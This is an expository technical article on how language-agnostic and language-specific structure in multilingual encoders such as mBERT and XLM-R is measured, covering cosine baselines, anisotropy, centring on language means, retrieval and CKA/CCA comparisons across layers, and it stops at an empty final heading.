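# Language-agnostic and language-specific structure in multilingual models: how it is measured and why the baseline matters

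## What is being measured, and what a baseline does

A multilingual language model is a single neural network trained on text in many languages. It represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers. Researchers ask how much of that vector depends on what the text means and how much on which language it is in. The part that stays the same across languages is language-agnostic structure (some papers write "language-neutral"), and the part that changes with the language is language-specific structure. The balance matters because a model with a lot of shared structure may learn a task from English examples and then perform it in Swahili without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer.

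Most of the evidence comes as scores. A score of 0.9 means very little without a baseline, which is the score the same measurement would give if the effect were absent. Researchers use several baselines, and the choice among them can reverse a conclusion.

### From text to vector

Much of this research concerns encoders, which are networks, or parts of networks, that turn text into vectors without generating new text. The two that appear most often are multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R). *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more recent encoder, trained on three trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages.

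The survey *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025) describes the common encoder design. The encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. mBERT has a single vocabulary of about 120,000 tokens for all its languages. Each token then gets a starting vector, 768 numbers long in mBERT, which also encodes the token's position in the text. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in mBERT. In each layer, self-attention mixes information from the other tokens, on both sides, into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The vector for "bank" therefore starts out much the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, but the two become more different as they pass through the layers.

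A word or sentence's representation at a given layer is the vector the model computes for it there. Each sentence has a representation at every layer, so studies have to say which layer they used. mBERT was trained to predict masked tokens and to judge whether two sentences were adjacent. Neither task directly rewards similar vectors for a sentence and its translation, so any similarity is a by-product.

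A ten-token sentence has ten vectors at each layer, and comparing two sentences requires one vector for each. The usual answer is mean pooling, which averages the token vectors:

$$h(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

The main alternative to mean pooling is to take the vector of a special token that mBERT's input format puts at the start of every text. In *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) used mBERT to find the translations of sentences, and got 77.6% right with mean pooling and 63.9% with the start-token vector. Pooling is also used for single words, since a tokeniser often breaks a word into pieces. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) found that multilingual models break words into more pieces than monolingual ones do.

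To compare two vectors, most studies use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The cosine of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths, but it does depend on the location of the origin, and this causes most of the trouble with baselines. Adding the same constant vector to both $u$ and $v$ changes their cosine but not the distance between them.

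### Three claims that tend to run together

"The model represents languages in a shared space" can mean at least three things, each with its own test.

One is that translations are close. Cross-lingual alignment is the degree to which translations lie closer together than texts with different meanings. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Transliterations Improve Crosslingual Alignment*, write the condition down formally. Let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the vectors of a translation pair, two texts in different languages with the same meaning. Alignment holds if, for every $i$,

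$$\mathrm{sim}(u_i, v_i) > \max_{j \neq i}\, \mathrm{sim}(u_i, v_j)$$

The condition compares similarities with each other, so a translation pair doesn't have to reach any minimum similarity. The natural test is retrieval, which searches all the sentences of another language for the vector nearest to each sentence's own and counts how often the result is the translation.

A different claim is that a sentence's language can be identified from its vector. Researchers test this by training a probe, a small classifier, to predict the language from the model's frozen representations.

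The remaining claim is that languages group by family, with Spanish near Italian and Czech near Russian. Researchers test this by averaging the vectors of many texts in each language, clustering the averages and comparing the clusters with the language family tree.

All three claims can be true of the same model, to a degree. Libovický and colleagues tested them on the same models. In mBERT, a linear probe named the right language, out of 73, for 96.0% of sentences. Retrieval found the right translation among 3,000 candidates 77.6% of the time, averaged over 30 directed language pairs. The clusters of language averages matched the real families with a score of 82.4 out of 100, compared with 62.1 for the random baseline. The three scores don't rise and fall together across models. XLM-R was better at retrieval (88.3%) and about as easy to probe for language (95.0%), but its clusters matched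 the families much less well (69.3, not far above the random baseline).

The two results are compatible. The probe needs only some direction in the space along which languages differ. Retrieval searches one target language at a time, so whatever that language's sentences have in common affects every candidate roughly equally and barely changes their ranking.

### The additive picture

A simple model of the vectors makes this precise. Libovický and colleagues, following earlier work on mBERT, supposed that a sentence vector is the sum of a component that identifies the language and a component that carries the meaning. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, writes a fuller version for single words. For concept $c$ in language $\ell$,

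$$e_{c,\ell} = \bar{e} + \mu_c + \lambda_\ell + \varepsilon_{c,\ell}$$

Here $\bar{e}$ is the mean over all concepts and languages. The concept part $\mu_c$ is the same in every language, the language offset $\lambda_\ell$ is the same for every concept, and $\varepsilon_{c,\ell}$ is the remainder that adding these parts cannot capture. The split is unique because the concept parts sum to zero across concepts and the offsets sum to zero across languages. The size of each part has to be measured and depends on the input. In the encoder of Meta's translation model NLLB-200, for example, the offsets make up 25.7% of the variance for isolated words and 3.8% for words inside a fixed English sentence.

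A toy example with two words and two languages shows what the offsets do to cosine similarity. Let "water" be (1, 0) and "stone" be (0, 1), and put the language on a third axis. Suppose language A has the value 3 there and language B the value 2. Then A's words are (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), and B's are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). For "water" in the two languages the cosine is

$$\frac{1 + 0 + 6}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{5}} = 0.99$$

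That looks like nearly perfect alignment. But "water" in A and "stone" in B, which have nothing to do with each other, score 0.85.

If B's value changes to −3 and everything else stays the same, "water" in A and "water" in B score −0.8, while "water" and "stone" within A score 0.9. The first two coordinates, which hold the meaning, have not changed, but anyone who saw only these scores would conclude that the model sorts words by language and ignores their meaning.

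The usual fix is centring, which means subtracting a mean vector before comparing. This can be the global mean, taken over all languages, or the language mean, taken over the sampled texts in one language.

| Pair | Offsets 3 and 2, raw | minus global mean | minus language mean | Offsets 3 and −3, raw | minus global mean | minus language mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same word, two languages | 0.99 | 0.33 | 1 | −0.80 | −0.89 | 1 |
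| Different words, two languages | 0.85 | −1 | −1 | −0.90 | −1 | −1 |
| Different words, one language | 0.90 (A), 0.80 (B) | −0.33 | −1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | −1 |

In both settings, translations score 1 and every other pair scores −1 once each language's own mean is subtracted. Subtracting the global mean removes part of the offsets when they are 3 and 2, but none when they are 3 and −3, because those offsets cancel and leave no language component in the global mean.

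All three claims are also true at once in the toy. With offsets 3 and 2, every word's nearest neighbour is its translation, and the third coordinate identifies the language. A third language with offset 2.9 is closer to A than to B, and a language family in this toy is just a group of languages with similar offsets. Retrieval is perfect even with offsets 3 and −3, because it searches only B's words, and a word's cosine with its translation (−0.8) is higher than with a different word (−0.9).

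Subtracting the language mean requires knowing the language of each text and sampling comparable content in each language. If the sample for B had contained only "water", its mean would have been the vector for "water", and centring would have reduced that vector to zero. The method also removes only what is constant across a language, so if a language treats its verbs differently from its nouns, that difference remains.

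### Anisotropy

With offsets 3 and 2, every pair of words in the toy example scores 0.8 or more, related or not. This happens because the common mean, (0.5, 0.5, 2.5), is long compared with the differences between the words' vectors, so all the vectors point in roughly the same direction. Real models also have this property, which is called anisotropy.

Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, measured it as the average cosine similarity over a sample $S$ of $n$ random sentence pairs, at layer $l$ of a model $f$:

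$$A(f_l) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \cos\big(f_l(x), f_l(y)\big)$$

At layer 8, the average similarity between random sentences was 0.92 for XLM-R, 0.73 for mBERT and 0.35 for a multilingual sentence encoder derived from XLM-R by further training. A translation pair that scores 0.9 is therefore slightly below the random average in XLM-R but far above it in the sentence encoder. Coordinate 588 alone contributed 0.77 of XLM-R's 0.92, much as the third axis does in the toy example. Anisotropy also differs between languages. In mBERT's last layer, random English sentences averaged 0.49 and random Swahili sentences 0.69, which skews any raw comparison of English pairs with Swahili pairs.

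Random pairs also score high in models that generate text. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) found average similarities between 0.86 and 0.99 for random pairs in 21 such models, at the layers where languages overlapped most. They consider this a defect of some measurements rather than of the models, since the two model families with the best zero-shot transfer were also among the most anisotropic. They recommend reporting the random-pair average alongside any similarity score.

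Liu and colleagues ran into this problem while training small models on Polish and Ukrainian. When they added copies of the training text in Latin script, the average similarity of translation pairs rose from 77 to 80 on a scale of 100, but random pairs also became more similar. On a set of 450 Bible sentences, retrieval from Polish to Ukrainian fell from 74.7% to 70.2%, and retrieval in the other direction barely changed. Tracking only the translation pairs would have made the change look like an improvement.

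*The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct real-world counterpart of the toy example. It compares two generative models that accept images as well as text, InternVL3.5-14B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using 4,146 image descriptions in eleven languages. Unrelated pairs, meaning texts in different languages with different meanings, had an average similarity of 0.65 in InternVL and 0.81 in Qwen. Translation pairs averaged 0.83 and 0.90, so Qwen looks better aligned by raw translation score, but InternVL has the larger margin over unrelated pairs (0.18 against 0.09). Subtracting the language means lowered the similarity of translations, but it also brought unrelated pairs down to almost exactly 0. The margins grew to 0.66 in InternVL and 0.69 in Qwen, which is stronger evidence of alignment in both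 models and puts them about level.

Another correction, which takes less computation, rescales the score without changing the vectors. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found random-pair averages above 0.90 in several of Alibaba's Qwen models, and normalises by $1-\mu$, where $\mu$ is the random-pair average. The standard formula of this type is $(s-\mu)/(1-\mu)$ for a raw score $s$. In the toy example with offsets 3 and 2, it turns 0.99 into 0.93, which is sensible. With offsets 3 and −3, and $\mu$ taken from unrelated pairs across the two languages, it turns −0.8 into 0.05. The formula therefore corrects for a large common mean but not for a large language offset.

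### The baselines in use

- Unrelated pairs show how similar any two texts are in a given model. Researchers often make them by shuffling translation pairs. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, set each Finnish sentence against 50 random English ones. It matters whether the unrelated texts come from one language or two: with offsets 3 and −3 the toy gives 0.9 for the former and −0.9 for the latter.
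- The language mean answers the question of what two texts still have in common after removal of everything typical of their languages.
- The global mean answers the same question for what is typical of the model as a whole, and leaves differences between languages in place.
- A neutral frame is a fixed sentence into which the researcher drops each word, such as Mathewson's "I saw a … near the river." The question is how much words differ when their surroundings do not. Like an average vector, the frame is a neutral reference, a comparison point meant to carry no information about the question, though whether it really carries none needs checking.
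- Matched control words test whether a result belongs to the chosen words or would appear for any words of the same kind. Mathewson compares concrete nouns from a standard list of basic vocabulary with other concrete nouns.
- Shuffled labels show what the method reports when there is nothing to find. For probes, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word type a random label and trained the probe on those. Accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one is the probe's selectivity, in the definition that the overview *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats. A probe with high accuracy and low selectivity may simply have memorised.
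- An untrained or monolingual model tells the researcher whether multilingual training is responsible for the effect at all. Leino and Tiedemann found that translations outscored random pairs even in a network with no training, perhaps because names look the same in Finnish and English. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared models that had each seen only one language. On centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged, translated sentences still averaged 0.70, against 0.15 for shuffled ones.
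- A second training seed shows how far two runs of one recipe differ by luck. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, credit a second language with changing a model's English only where the bilingual model departs from an English-only one by more than English-only runs depart from each other.

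## Finding translations with multilingual BERT: translation pairs or language averages as the reference

Google trained mBERT on the Wikipedias of 104 languages without marking which language each text was in. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, found that the model could still apply a task learned in one language to another. After training on part-of-speech labels in Urdu alone, it labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly, though Urdu and Hindi use different scripts. To find out why, they examined the model's vectors.

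### An offset from translation pairs

They reasoned that in a truly multilingual space, the step from a sentence to its translation should depend on the two languages and not on the sentence. So they took 5,000 sentence pairs from WMT16, the data of a yearly machine-translation competition, and ran each sentence through mBERT separately. At every layer they used mean pooling, leaving out the special tokens at the start and end. With $u_i$ for an English sentence, $v_i$ for its German translation and $M$ for the number of pairs, the offset at a given layer is

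$$o = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(v_i - u_i)$$

They added $o$ to each English vector, found the nearest German vector by Euclidean distance, and counted how often it belonged to the correct translation.

Accuracy was above 50% at all but the bottom layers and fell in the last few. A random guess among 5,000 sentences would be right 0.02% of the time. English–Russian and Hindi–Urdu gave similar curves. Pires and colleagues suggest that the lowest layers still reflect individual tokens, which differ between languages, and that the last layers need language-specific information to predict a missing word.

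Half of 5,000 is a lot better than chance, but chance isn't the only baseline of interest. The paper gives no accuracy for the same search without the offset. It therefore shows that translations sit close together after a constant shift, and leaves open how much the shift contributed. (Later work sometimes credits the paper with showing that the offset raises accuracy.)

### Centring on language averages

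The paired offset requires translations, which are scarce for most languages. Libovický and colleagues instead centred each language on its mean, which they estimated from about 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. They expected the meanings of particular sentences to average out, so that the mean would mostly reflect function words and common constructions, which recur in every text of a language.

Their main test was retrieving translations by cosine similarity, using 3,000 sentences that exist in six languages. Besides mBERT and XLM-R, they tested three relatives of mBERT: UDify, which other researchers had trained further on grammatical analysis in 75 languages; a version they trained themselves to hide the language from a classifier; and the smaller DistilmBERT. They compared these models with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector and were aligned across languages with bilingual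 dictionaries.

They also learned a projection for each language, fitting a matrix on 500 to 3,000 translation pairs to map a sentence's vector as closely as possible onto the vector of its English translation.

| Model | Retrieval, raw | Retrieval, centred | Retrieval, projected | Language identified, raw | Language identified, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors | 11.3% | 49.6% | 65.0% | 99.5% | 2.3% |
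| mBERT | 77.6% | 83.8% | 98.3% | 96.0% | 85.3% |
| UDify | 31.4% | 56.4% | 90.6% | 95.9% | 85.4% |
| Language-hiding mBERT | 75.5% | 82.8% | 98.3% | 95.1% | 85.5% |
| DistilmBERT | 60.0% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 95.3% | 82.6% |
| XLM-R | 88.3% | 92.3% | 99.6% | 95.0% | 84.6% |

Centring helped every model, but in mBERT it removed only about a quarter of the retrieval errors (from 22.4% to 16.2%), while the projection removed more than nine tenths. A matrix can rotate and stretch the space as well as shift it, so a constant offset evidently leaves out much of the difference between the languages in mBERT. The comparison somewhat favours the projection, because its training pairs came from the same competition as the test sentences, while the language means came from Wikipedia.

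The language identification columns support the same conclusion. After centring, a linear classifier could still identify the language of 85.3% of sentences. For the static word vectors, tested on 44 languages, centring reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so their language signal was a constant that subtraction could remove.

There is less evidence that centring helps on the two remaining tasks. Word alignment means matching the words of a sentence to the words of its translation, which Libovický and colleagues did by finding the set of links with the lowest total cosine distance. mBERT's F1 scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 on five language pairs, and it beat the statistical aligner FastAlign on all five, even though FastAlign was trained on a million extra sentence pairs. They report no centred scores because they argue that centring changes every distance by the same amount and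 so cannot change the links. That isn't strictly true of cosine distance. In the toy example with offsets 3 and 2, subtracting the language means raised the cosine for "water" and its translation by 0.01 and lowered the one for "water" and "stone" by 1.85.

Translation quality estimation predicts how much a human would have to edit a machine translation, using only the source and the translation. Raw sentence distances did not predict the amount of editing. After centring, the correlation was 0.005 for mBERT and 0.001 for XLM-R, and projection raised it only to 0.163 and 0.190. A small network given only mBERT's vector for the source sentence reached 0.362, so most of what was predictable came from the difficulty of the source.

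### When the two references agree

The paired offset and the difference between two language means look like different quantities. On the same paired sentences they are equal, because a mean of differences is a difference of means:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(v_i - u_i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} v_i - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} u_i = \bar v - \bar u$$

The pairing therefore doesn't affect the offset, which stays the same if the German sentences are shuffled. Pires and colleagues needed two sets of sentences with the same content, but they didn't need to know which sentence translated which.

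Under Euclidean distance the two methods also retrieve the same sentences, since

$$\|(u_i + \bar v - \bar u) - v_j\| = \|(u_i - \bar u) - (v_j - \bar v)\|$$

The left side shifts the English sentence into the German region and the right side centres both languages.

The equality fails when the two means come from different texts. In the additive picture, and ignoring the remainder term, the mean of a sample in language A is $\bar e + \lambda_A + m_A$, where $m_A$ is the average of the concept parts in the sample, or roughly its topic. The estimated offset from A to B is then

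$$(\lambda_B - \lambda_A) + (m_B - m_A)$$

The first bracket is the language offset. The second is a difference in topic, which disappears only if the samples cover the same topics on average.

The toy example shows how different word frequencies distort the difference between language means. "Water" and "stone" are (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) in language A, and (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) in language B. Suppose the sample for A has nine occurrences of "water" to one of "stone", and the sample for B has the reverse. The means are then (0.9, 0.1, 3) and (0.1, 0.9, 2).

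| Offset from A to B | Where A's "water" lands | Distance to B's "water" | Distance to B's "stone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 3) | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Both words equally often in both samples: (0, 0, −1) | (1, 0, 2) | 0 | 1.41 |
| Lopsided samples: (−0.8, 0.8, −1) | (0.2, 0.8, 2) | 1.13 | 0.28 |

With the lopsided samples, A's "water" retrieves "stone". A's "stone" still retrieves "stone", so accuracy drops from 100% without correction to 50%. When the imbalance is mirrored like this, the error appears once "water" makes up more than three quarters of A's sample.

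Samples can also be off-topic in the same way in both languages, for example when all the means come from an encyclopedia and the test sentences from the news. The topic terms then cancel in the offset, so a search by Euclidean distance is unaffected. But every centred test vector still contains the difference between the average news topic and the average encyclopedia topic, which raises the cosine similarity of unrelated pairs.

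Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, tested how much this matters in generative models. They trained a probe in one language to detect questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?", and applied it in another language after shifting the vectors by the difference between the two languages' means. The languages were English, Thai and Chinese. They computed the means once from about 480 parallel questions and once from about 7,000 questions per language that were not translations of each other.

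| Accuracy of the transferred probe | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 17 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 53.10 | 66.25 | 85.25 | 86.03 |
| Means from parallel questions | 75.57 | 78.90 | 86.53 | 86.48 |
| Means from non-parallel questions | 71.98 | 77.85 | 86.00 | 86.56 |

So the leak lowers the score by at most 3.6 points here, in an early layer where the shift itself raises it by about 20. The 3.6 is probably an overestimate, because the parallel questions also came from the same dataset as the test and the others did not. But a yes-or-no probe is a coarse test, and a small error in the offset would presumably matter more when picking one sentence out of thousands.

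*ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) addresses the topic term, which arises because a language's mean vector reflects the content of the corpus as well as the language. It computes the means on a corpus that exists in all the languages, then subtracts their average from each. This isolates $\lambda_\ell$ if the content is the same in every language. If it isn't, the method doesn't remove the topic term, because subtracting the same vector from every mean leaves the differences between them unchanged, including those due to topic.

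### Shifting one language or centring both

The methods are equivalent under Euclidean distance, but most later work uses cosine. In *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020), working at the same time as Libovický and colleagues, used the same language means in two ways, either subtracting each language's mean from its vectors or shifting one language's vectors onto another's by the difference in means. They did both at layer 8 of mBERT, with mean pooling.

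On all four language pairs of the BUCC retrieval benchmark, shifting improved the raw score and centring lowered it. For English and German, the test scores were 63.2 raw, 59.6 centred and 65.8 shifted. On the Tatoeba benchmark, shifting improved retrieval for eight of eleven languages, while centring improved it for none. Both lowered the score for Vietnamese (61.0 raw, 51.2 centred, 51.5 shifted).

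Centring and shifting use the same means, so the gap between them must come from cosine similarity. Liu, Hsu and colleagues explain it by vector length. A shifted vector includes the other language's mean and stays long, while a centred vector is short, so the same error in the estimated mean changes the centred vector's direction more. For example, an error of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 10 turns it by about 6 degrees, but the same error turns a vector of length 2 by about 27 degrees.

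This conflicts with Libovický and colleagues' finding that centring helped the same model under the same similarity measure. The studies used different test sentences and took their means from different data. Liu, Hsu and colleagues computed them on the retrieval data itself, while Libovický and colleagues used Wikipedia. Means from the test data should fit better, so if anything centring should have helped more in the study by Liu, Hsu and colleagues. Nobody seems to have explained the disagreement.

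The origin has the same effect in newer models. In *SHIFT*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied retrievers, which are encoders built for search. They estimated an offset for each language from 533,000 passages machine-translated out of English, and subtracted it from the documents to move them towards the English queries. For comparison, they centred queries and documents on language means from the same collection. The scores below are nDCG@20, averaged over four benchmarks. nDCG@20 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first twenty results.

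| Retriever | No correction | Centred | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| embeddinggemma-300m | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.765 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.633 | 0.721 | 0.737 |
| bge-m3 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.717 |

If both methods used the same passages, the advantage can't come from using translation pairs instead of language averages, because by the equality above the offset is just the difference between the two means. For multilingual-e5-large, part of the advantage may come from tuning: Jang and colleagues subtracted only 0.6 of the offset, the fraction that scored best on these benchmarks, and centring had no such setting. But for bge-m3 they subtracted the full offset, and centring still scored lower than no correction. Their explanation is that centring can remove meaning along with language when a model is already well aligned.

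### Removing variances as well as means

Zhao, Eger and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Language-Agnostic Multilingual Representations*, took centring a step further. They started from 500 German–English word translations and a set of random word pairs. In the last layer of XLM-R, both kinds of pair had a cosine of nearly 1, so the score couldn't tell a translation from a random pair. They then passed the last layer's vectors through batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, coordinate by coordinate:

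$$\bar f = \frac{f - \mu_\beta}{\sqrt{\sigma_\beta^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\mu_\beta$ and $\sigma_\beta^2$ are the mean and variance over a small batch of texts, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division also keeps a few large coordinates from dominating the cosine, as they do in XLM-R.

They compared this with re-mapping, which trains the encoder further on translation pairs so that the vectors of translated words move closer together. The evaluation covered 19 languages and two tasks. One was zero-shot transfer on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). The other was scoring a translation against its source without a reference translation, measured by correlation with human judgments (times 100).

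| Model and change | Inference | Translation scoring |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT, normalised | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| mBERT, re-mapped | +5.2 | +7.6 |
| mBERT, both | +7.6 | +10.1 |
| XLM-R, normalised | +2.5 | +27.1 |
| XLM-R, re-mapped | −0.2 | +11.6 |
| XLM-R, both | +2.8 | +33.5 |

Normalisation, which needs no translations, was more consistent than re-mapping. Re-mapping pulls translations together but does not push unrelated words apart, and Zhao and colleagues think this is why it failed to help XLM-R on natural language inference.

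XLM-R's 27-point gain from normalisation started from a low baseline. Before normalisation, XLM-R scored 12.9 on translation scoring and mBERT scored 38.0. Adding the gains from normalisation brings them to 40.0 and 39.7, so XLM-R's gain closed a gap that anisotropy had caused in the last layer. One layer earlier, the combined gain for XLM-R was less than 15 points, compared with almost 30 in the last layer.

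It is also unclear how much of the method's benefit comes from removing language means. Zhao and colleagues got the best inference results with batches of eight texts, and larger batches helped less. If removing the means were the only reason the method worked, larger batches should have helped more, because they give a better estimate of each language's mean.

### Ranks and averages

Translation scoring, like quality estimation, uses the similarity score of a pair, while retrieval uses only the order of the candidates for each query, so the two can disagree. If every translation scores 0.98 but some wrong candidate always scores 0.99, the average similarity of translations is high and retrieval is always wrong. Retrieval is perfect if every translation scores 0.30 and the best wrong candidate scores 0.10, even though the average is low.

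The vision-language models that Zheng and colleagues studied come close to this in practice. The researchers searched for matching image descriptions between English and ten other languages, computing the language means from 2,085 descriptions and testing on 2,061 others. Every language had the same descriptions, so differences in topic could not affect the offsets.

| Model | Translation cosine, raw | Translation cosine, centred | Retrieval, raw | Retrieval, centred |
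|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.775 | 0.648 | 97.1% | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.895 | 0.689 | 96.4% | 99.97% |

Centring lowered the average cosine of translations but made retrieval almost perfect. The clearest case is Hindi, whose translation cosine with English in InternVL dropped from 0.68 to 0.56 while retrieval rose from 88.5% to 99.97%. Centring would seem to have damaged the alignment if judged by the average cosine alone.

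Retrieval accuracy also depends on the pool of candidates. A larger pool makes the task harder, so 50% among 5,000 sentences and 77.6% among 3,000 are not directly comparable. The languages in the pool matter more. A language offset hardly affects the order of candidates from one language, but in a mixed pool it can determine which candidate ranks first. In the toy example with offsets 3 and −3, a search for A's "water" in a pool of both languages ranks A's "stone" (0.9) ahead of B's "water" (−0.8).

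Search engines for multilingual collections face this case. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) describe in *LANGSAE EDITING* how the language signal raises the similarity of same-language texts and crowds out relevant texts in other languages. In *SHIFT*, Jang and colleagues use one benchmark in which every passage exists in 14 languages, so each query has 14 correct answers. With Chinese queries, multilingual-e5-large placed only 19.5% of the correct non-Chinese passages among its top twenty results. After they subtracted the offsets, it placed 80.2% of them there.

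## Do languages converge or diverge through the layers? A dispute over mBERT

Pires and colleagues retrieved translations poorly from mBERT's lowest layers, well from the layers above them, and somewhat less well from the last few. In the same year, Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019) reported in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization* that the languages in mBERT become less similar with depth. They used XNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs for natural language inference, in 28 languages, and made 14 of the versions with Google Translate. They ran 15,000 examples through the model, used the start token's vector to summarize each, and compared languages with PWCCA, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that the next part defines. The score was highest near the input and fell steadily until the final layer, where it jumped. Fine-tuning the model on the inference task gave the same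 pattern. They concluded that mBERT has no interlingua, a common representation of meaning, and that it separates languages more finely in higher layers.

Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, found nearly the reverse. They mean-pooled the representations of translated sentences and compared them with CKA. In their fine-tuned models, the similarity between English and Russian rose to about 0.78 at layer 5 and then fell. Similarity followed the same pattern for other languages and in mBERT before fine-tuning.

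Muller and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't use a similarity score. They replaced the weights in two layers of mBERT with random values, fine-tuned the model on English parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence), and tested it on English and other languages. The table gives the change in parsing score relative to mBERT with no layers replaced, which scored 88.98 on English and 53.23 on the other languages.

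| Layers replaced | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | −0.96 | −15.77 |
| 3–4 | −0.66 | −6.51 |
| 5–6 | −0.93 | −3.39 |
| 7–8 | −0.55 | −1.47 |
| 9–10 | +0.04 | +0.29 |
| 11–12 | −0.09 | +1.00 |

The lower layers matter more for transfer between languages than for unfamiliar text in general. When Muller and colleagues replaced the two lowest layers, performance fell by 0.91 points on English literature and by 5.82 points on French translations of the original English test sentences. This is hard to reconcile with languages being most alike at the input and less alike in later layers. Muller and colleagues noted the conflict with Singh and colleagues but did not resolve it.

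A third result does not fully support either side. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, trained eight-layer encoders on two languages at a time and also used mean pooling and CKA. They found that the two languages' representations were most similar in the first few layers and least similar in the last few, though later papers often cite them for finding that languages align and then partly separate. The fall at the end agrees with Muller and colleagues, but there is no long rise before it. Similarity may peak almost immediately in models with two languages and eight layers.

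### What the scores compare

Cosine similarity compares two vectors, while these scores compare two sets of vectors. Let $X$ be a table with one row for each of $n$ English sentences and one column for each of the $p$ neurons (the coordinates of the vector) in a layer. Let $Y$ be the same table for the translations, in the same order. Every method here starts by subtracting each column's mean from that column.

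Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the English neurons and a weighted sum of the other language's neurons that rise and fall together across the sentences as closely as possible. It then looks for another such pair, uncorrelated with the pair before, and so on:

$$\rho_i = \max_{w_X^i,\,w_Y^i} \mathrm{corr}(Xw_X^i,\; Yw_Y^i), \qquad \bar\rho = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

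Two variants matter in the dispute. SVCCA first throws away the directions in which the vectors vary little, then runs CCA on the rest. PWCCA, which *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) introduced, keeps everything but replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A correlation counts for more if its direction $h_i = Xw_X^i$ accounts for more of the layer's activity:

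$$\rho_{PW} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$.

CKA works from the similarities between sentences. It takes the dot product of every English sentence with every other English sentence, does the same in the other language, and measures how well the two tables of dot products agree. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, showed that the linear version needs only the neurons:

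$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The two families are closer than they look. Let $u_X^i$ be the main directions of variation in English, $\lambda_X^i$ the amount of variance along each, and likewise for $Y$. Then

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_i\rho_i^2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

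CCA treats all directions equally. CKA weights them by variance, so a few large directions can decide the score.

Kornblith and colleagues also worked out which changes to the vectors leave each score the same. CCA is unaffected by any invertible linear change to either set, even one that stretches a single direction a thousandfold. They proved that any score with this property gives the same result for all vectors once there are as many neurons as examples. CKA is unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling, but it changes under uneven stretching. PWCCA also changes under rotation, because its weights depend on the individual neurons.

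### Tracing the conflict

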